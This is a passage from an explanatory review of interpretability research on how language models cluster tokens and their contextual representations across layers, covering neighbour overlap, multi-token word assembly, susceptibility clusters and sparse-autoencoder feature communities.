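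A clear cluster of months at the starting month's position in the last third of the layers may therefore have little influence on the answer. Haim and McNamee found the same pattern for weekdays and clock times. Their shifts replaced one month with another, which shows that the model uses the specific month but doesn't show whether it uses the group of months.

### Measuring how much of a group survives

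The simplest test is to average each token's vectors over many sentences at each layer, then count how many of the token's nearest neighbours are the same as in the embedding table. Khatir and colleagues used this measure, called neighbour overlap, to compare models, and *From Associations to Activations* (2026) uses it to compare a model's layers with other similarity spaces.

Averaging a token's occurrences hides ambiguity, so a second measure should treat each occurrence separately. For each one, the measure is the share of the ten nearest other tokens that belong to the original group. Each token counts once, and the occurrence's own token is excluded, because otherwise the nearest neighbours of one "March" would often be other occurrences of "March". For the twelve months in a sample of 500 tokens, the share expected by chance is 11/499, or about 2%. If the share were 90% in the embedding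 table and 60% at layer 10, the group would be looser but still there. If "May" scored high in dates and near zero elsewhere, only its date uses would have stayed near the other months.

Two controls would make the result easier to interpret:

- Months occur in similar sentences, so the surrounding words alone could make their vectors similar. Putting months and unrelated words into the same sentences removes this difference.
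- Combining the trained embedding table with randomly initialised layers shows how much of the group survives without any learned processing.

Each depth in a model seems to have its own arrangement of neighbours, which different models largely share. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the neighbours of 2,048 web texts in 24 models, using the vector at each text's last token. For one text, layers 10 and 30 of Llama 3.1 8B had none of their ten nearest neighbours in common, but layer 10 shared seven of its ten with layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where chance would give about 0.05. Low overlap with the table therefore doesn't mean that a later layer is disorganised, and groups from two models should be compared at the same relative depth.

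### Words split into several tokens

A word like "Tokenization" has no row in GPT-2's input table, so any group that contains it has to form inside the model. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied how this happens, mainly in Llama 2 7B. They split words that are normally one token (for example, "cats" into "ca" and "ts") and compared the vector at the last piece with every row of the input table. At layer 15, the closest row was the whole word's in more than 80% of cases.

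For words with no embedding row of their own, researchers inserted the vector of the word's last piece into a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5–7, the model produced the right word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. The model may not assemble these words into one vector, or it may do so in a form that this prompt can't decode.

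Kaplan and colleagues also showed that the model uses the assembled words. They split country names in two and asked the model for the capitals, which it got right 88% of the time. Removing the MLP outputs that matched the whole country name, which affected about 5% of layers, lowered accuracy to 41%. Removing the same number of MLP outputs at random lowered it to 74%.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) located the assembly more precisely by comparing pairs of split words. For example, "po" + "or" and "err" + "or" end in the same piece, but Llama 2 7B reconstructs "poor" much better than "error". Copying the attention output of the model's second layer from the successful word to the failed one closed an average of 53% of the gap between them across 6,409 such pairs. When the words shared their first piece instead, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the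 gap, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. So attention brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece.

Twelve models showed the same division of labour. Assembly took 1–5 layers in models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, and 5–10 layers in models that learn a vector for each position.

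Kaplan and colleagues think the MLP layers retrieve words from a kind of internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter reject a simple lookup because scaling the MLP's output from zero to full strength improved the match gradually, without a threshold. I don't find this convincing, because scaling a looked-up vector would have the same effect. Varying the MLP's input would be a better test. Their experiments also cover only words that have a single-token form, so they can't show how the model assembles rare words and names.

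With this method, a group analysis can include words that are split into several tokens. It can use the vector at a word's last token, from a layer where the model has already combined the tokens, and take the vectors of single-token words from the same layer. In Llama 2 7B, that is about layer 2 for two-token words and layer 6 for six-token words, counting from zero.

Kaplan and colleagues also added assembled words to the input and output tables as new rows. They used single-token words to fit a rotation from the layer's vectors to each table, then trained a small correction. With the new rows, the model predicted 51.9% of tokens in Wikipedia text correctly, compared with 52.2% before. A researcher could add such rows to the neighbour graph and check whether they join the expected groups.

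### Clustering words in context

Researchers were clustering contextual representations well before the recent work on token embeddings. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) used hierarchical clustering to divide about 210,000 word occurrences from news text into 1,000 clusters at each layer of BERT. Three annotators examined 279 clusters from the last layer and judged 243 (87%) meaningful. The paper reports no baseline, so we don't know how many random clusters the annotators would also have judged meaningful.

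Words of the same type sometimes fell into different clusters depending on their use. Decimal numbers in percentages formed one cluster and those in amounts of money formed another, even though "9.6" can appear in both. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), which uses the same method, shows "trump" in several clusters for its different meanings.

Dalvi and colleagues also compared each layer's clusters with existing categories. At the embedding layer, the clusters mainly grouped words that share a string of letters, partly because the researchers averaged the vectors of a split word's pieces, which makes words with a common piece similar. Matches with WordNet, a database of word meanings, were also most frequent at the embedding layer and became less frequent after the middle layers. Matches with grammatical categories were more frequent in the middle and upper layers.

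This seems to conflict with *From Tokens to Thoughts*, which found that agreement with psychological categories is higher at a model's best layer than in its input embeddings. But that study put every item into the same sentence, while news sentences vary in grammar. A category of meaning may still be present in the later layers but harder to find when the sentences differ.

Newer models show a similar shift from surface features to grammar. Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, used linguistic features of short texts to predict how many independent directions the vectors around each text vary in. In Pythia, Qwen and Apertus models, surface features such as text length mattered more in early layers, and features such as verb structure in later ones.

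Hierarchical clustering needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors, which limited the early work. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, replaced it with k-means. On the same data, 60% of the k-means clusters matched a part of speech, compared with 48% of the hierarchical ones. But they had fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, which shifts its last layers towards those categories, so the figures don't describe an ordinary model. K-means needs less memory, which also let them analyse Llama 2.

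In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) modelled the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B as up to 32,000 overlapping regions, each with its own centre and main directions of variation. They then used these regions to intervene on the models. Some regions were narrow, covering a single word such as "National", and others covered broad themes such as films or emotions. When they used more regions, most of Gemma's became narrow, while most of Llama's stayed broad. A group of token embeddings could therefore match a single region in one model but be spread over many single-word regions in another.

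They also moved the model's vectors towards a region's centre to steer its output. In most settings this worked better than steering with sparse-autoencoder features, the usual alternative. Like moving "winter" towards "beautiful", this shows that a vector's position matters, but it doesn't show whether the boundaries between regions matter too.

### Susceptibility clusters

Two occurrences can have similar vectors even if the model processes them differently. *Towards Spectroscopy* instead groups occurrences by how the model's predictions respond to changes in its attention heads. It studies Pythia-14M, a very small model with 14 million parameters.

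The method samples many slightly altered versions of the trained weights. For a token y that follows a context x, the susceptibility to an attention head C is

χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L]

Here ℓ is the loss on token y in context x, L is the model's average loss, and φ is the rise in L when only head C changes. The loss on a token is lower when the model gives that token a higher probability.

As a simplified example, suppose three altered versions of a head raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If they raise the loss on one token by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the differences ℓ − L change by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and χ is about −0.007. If they don't affect the loss on another token, its χ is about +0.007. A negative value therefore means that a prediction depends on the head more than the average prediction does. Each occurrence gets one value per head, and these values form the vector to be clustered.

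The method measures how the model predicts a token, not how it processes that token as input. In "3*4", for example, it measures how the model predicts "*" after "3". The clusters are therefore more like groups in an output table than in an input table.

#### Clustering by conductance

The study computed these vectors for 780,000 occurrences from 13 kinds of text, including code, scientific papers and legal documents. It linked each vector to its 45 nearest neighbours and looked for sets with low conductance. The conductance of a set is the weight of the links that leave it, divided by the total link weight of its members or of the remaining nodes, whichever is smaller.

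In the earlier six-token example, the triangle A, B, C has one outgoing link and a total of 7, so its conductance is 1/7, or about 0.14. The pair A, B has a conductance of 2/4, or 0.5, and so does the set A, B, C, D.

The algorithm finds such sets one at a time:

1. Pick a random occurrence as the seed.
2. Simulate a random walk along the links that jumps back to the seed with probability 0.001 at each step, and rank the occurrences by how often the walk visits them.
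3. Calculate the conductance of the top two, the top three and so on, and take the set with the lowest value.
4. If the set has fewer than 20 members, discard the seed. If it contains over 99% of the ranked occurrences, treat them all as part of the dense main body and remove them without recording a cluster.
5. Otherwise, record the set as a cluster and remove its members.
6. Repeat until less than 0.1% of the occurrences remain.

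Unlike Louvain, this method can leave an occurrence out of every cluster. But it still puts each occurrence in at most one cluster, and the result can depend on the order of the seeds.

#### What the clusters contain

The method found 510 clusters. The asterisk has two clusters for multiplication and one for italics. The slash has separate clusters for fractions, dates and file paths, and the opening bracket has separate ones for function calls and lists of options.

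Other clusters combine different tokens that play the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. One contains months and seasons, so at least one familiar category of tokens has a rough counterpart in how this model makes predictions.

About half of the clusters (259) matched a sparse-autoencoder feature from the larger Pythia-70M. The clusters also stayed fairly well separated when the researchers recalculated the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Their conductance was well below 1, compared with about 1 for random sets. Random sets are a weak baseline, though, because many clusters contain a single repeated token, and almost any set of occurrences of one token might have lower conductance than a random set. Shuffling occurrences among clusters that share a token would test whether the split by context also holds in the larger models.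 When the researchers clustered the larger models directly, they found only 241 to 358 clusters.

### Communities of learned features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to describe each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, respond to a recognisable topic or type of word. Several features can be active on the same occurrence of a token, so "Paris" could activate one for cities and another for French words instead of belonging to just one group.

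Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, linked features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small if they tended to be active on the same tokens, then used the Louvain and Leiden algorithms to group the linked features into communities. In one community, a feature for panic and anxiety continued through six layers. In another, a feature for "evidence" in general led to a later one for evidence in court, the kind of split one would expect as the model takes in context.

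More than half of the features at each layer had no close match in the next layer, and in later layers the share rose to about 80%. But a close match required a correlation of at least 0.95, and each layer has its own autoencoder, which may divide the same information differently. The model could therefore be dropping much less information than these percentages imply. When Balcells and colleagues switched features off, they found that the correlation between two features was only weakly related to the effect of one on the other.

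### Which groups say most about computation?

| What is grouped | What makes two of them neighbours | What the groups alone can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Similar rows in the embedding table | Anything that depends on context |
| Occurrences, by internal vector | Similar vectors at one layer | Whether later layers read the similarity |
| Occurrences, by susceptibility | Predictions that depend on the attention heads in similar ways | What information the heads use |
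| Learned features | Activity on the same occurrences | Whether one feature affects the other |

Susceptibility clusters come closest to evidence about computation, because they depend on how predictions change when the model's weights change. But two predictions can rely on the same heads for different reasons, and the clusters don't show how the model processes a token it has read. Grouping token occurrences by their internal vectors and then intervening on those vectors is a more direct way to test whether later layers use the fact that "Paris" is a city.

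### Testing whether later layers read a group

Suppose the embedding table has a group of cities and a group of first names. The following procedure tests whether the group of cities has a counterpart that later layers read:

1. Use half of each group to calculate averages and keep the other half for testing.
2. Collect at least 20 natural sentences for each token, and write some neutral ones that suit both groups, such as "I often think about Paris".
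3. At each layer, measure the share of a city's neighbours that are cities, and train a classifier to separate the groups. Compare both results with random groups matched for size and frequency, and with the randomly initialised layers. If neither result beats these baselines at any layer, there is no visible counterpart.
4. At each layer in turn, add the difference between the average name and the average city to a test city's vector. Then ask whether the word is a place or a person, using the same controls as for changes to the embeddings.
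5. Note the last layer at which this shift changes the answer. Clusters at the token's position after that layer probably don't matter for this question.
6. Restore the internal vectors and instead move the city's embedding towards the names. Check whether its vector at an earlier layer than the one in step 5 also moves towards the names.
7. Keep the altered embedding, but undo the movement between the group averages at that earlier layer. See whether the answer changes back from "person" to "place".

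If the shift in step 4 works for nearly all the cities and the answer changes back in step 7, later layers use a counterpart of the original group. If step 4 works but the answer doesn't change back, later layers can use such a group, but the embedding affects the answer through another path. Other positions may have copied the information before the layer where the researcher undid the change.

The neutral sentences should decide the result, because the other words in the natural ones may give the answer away.
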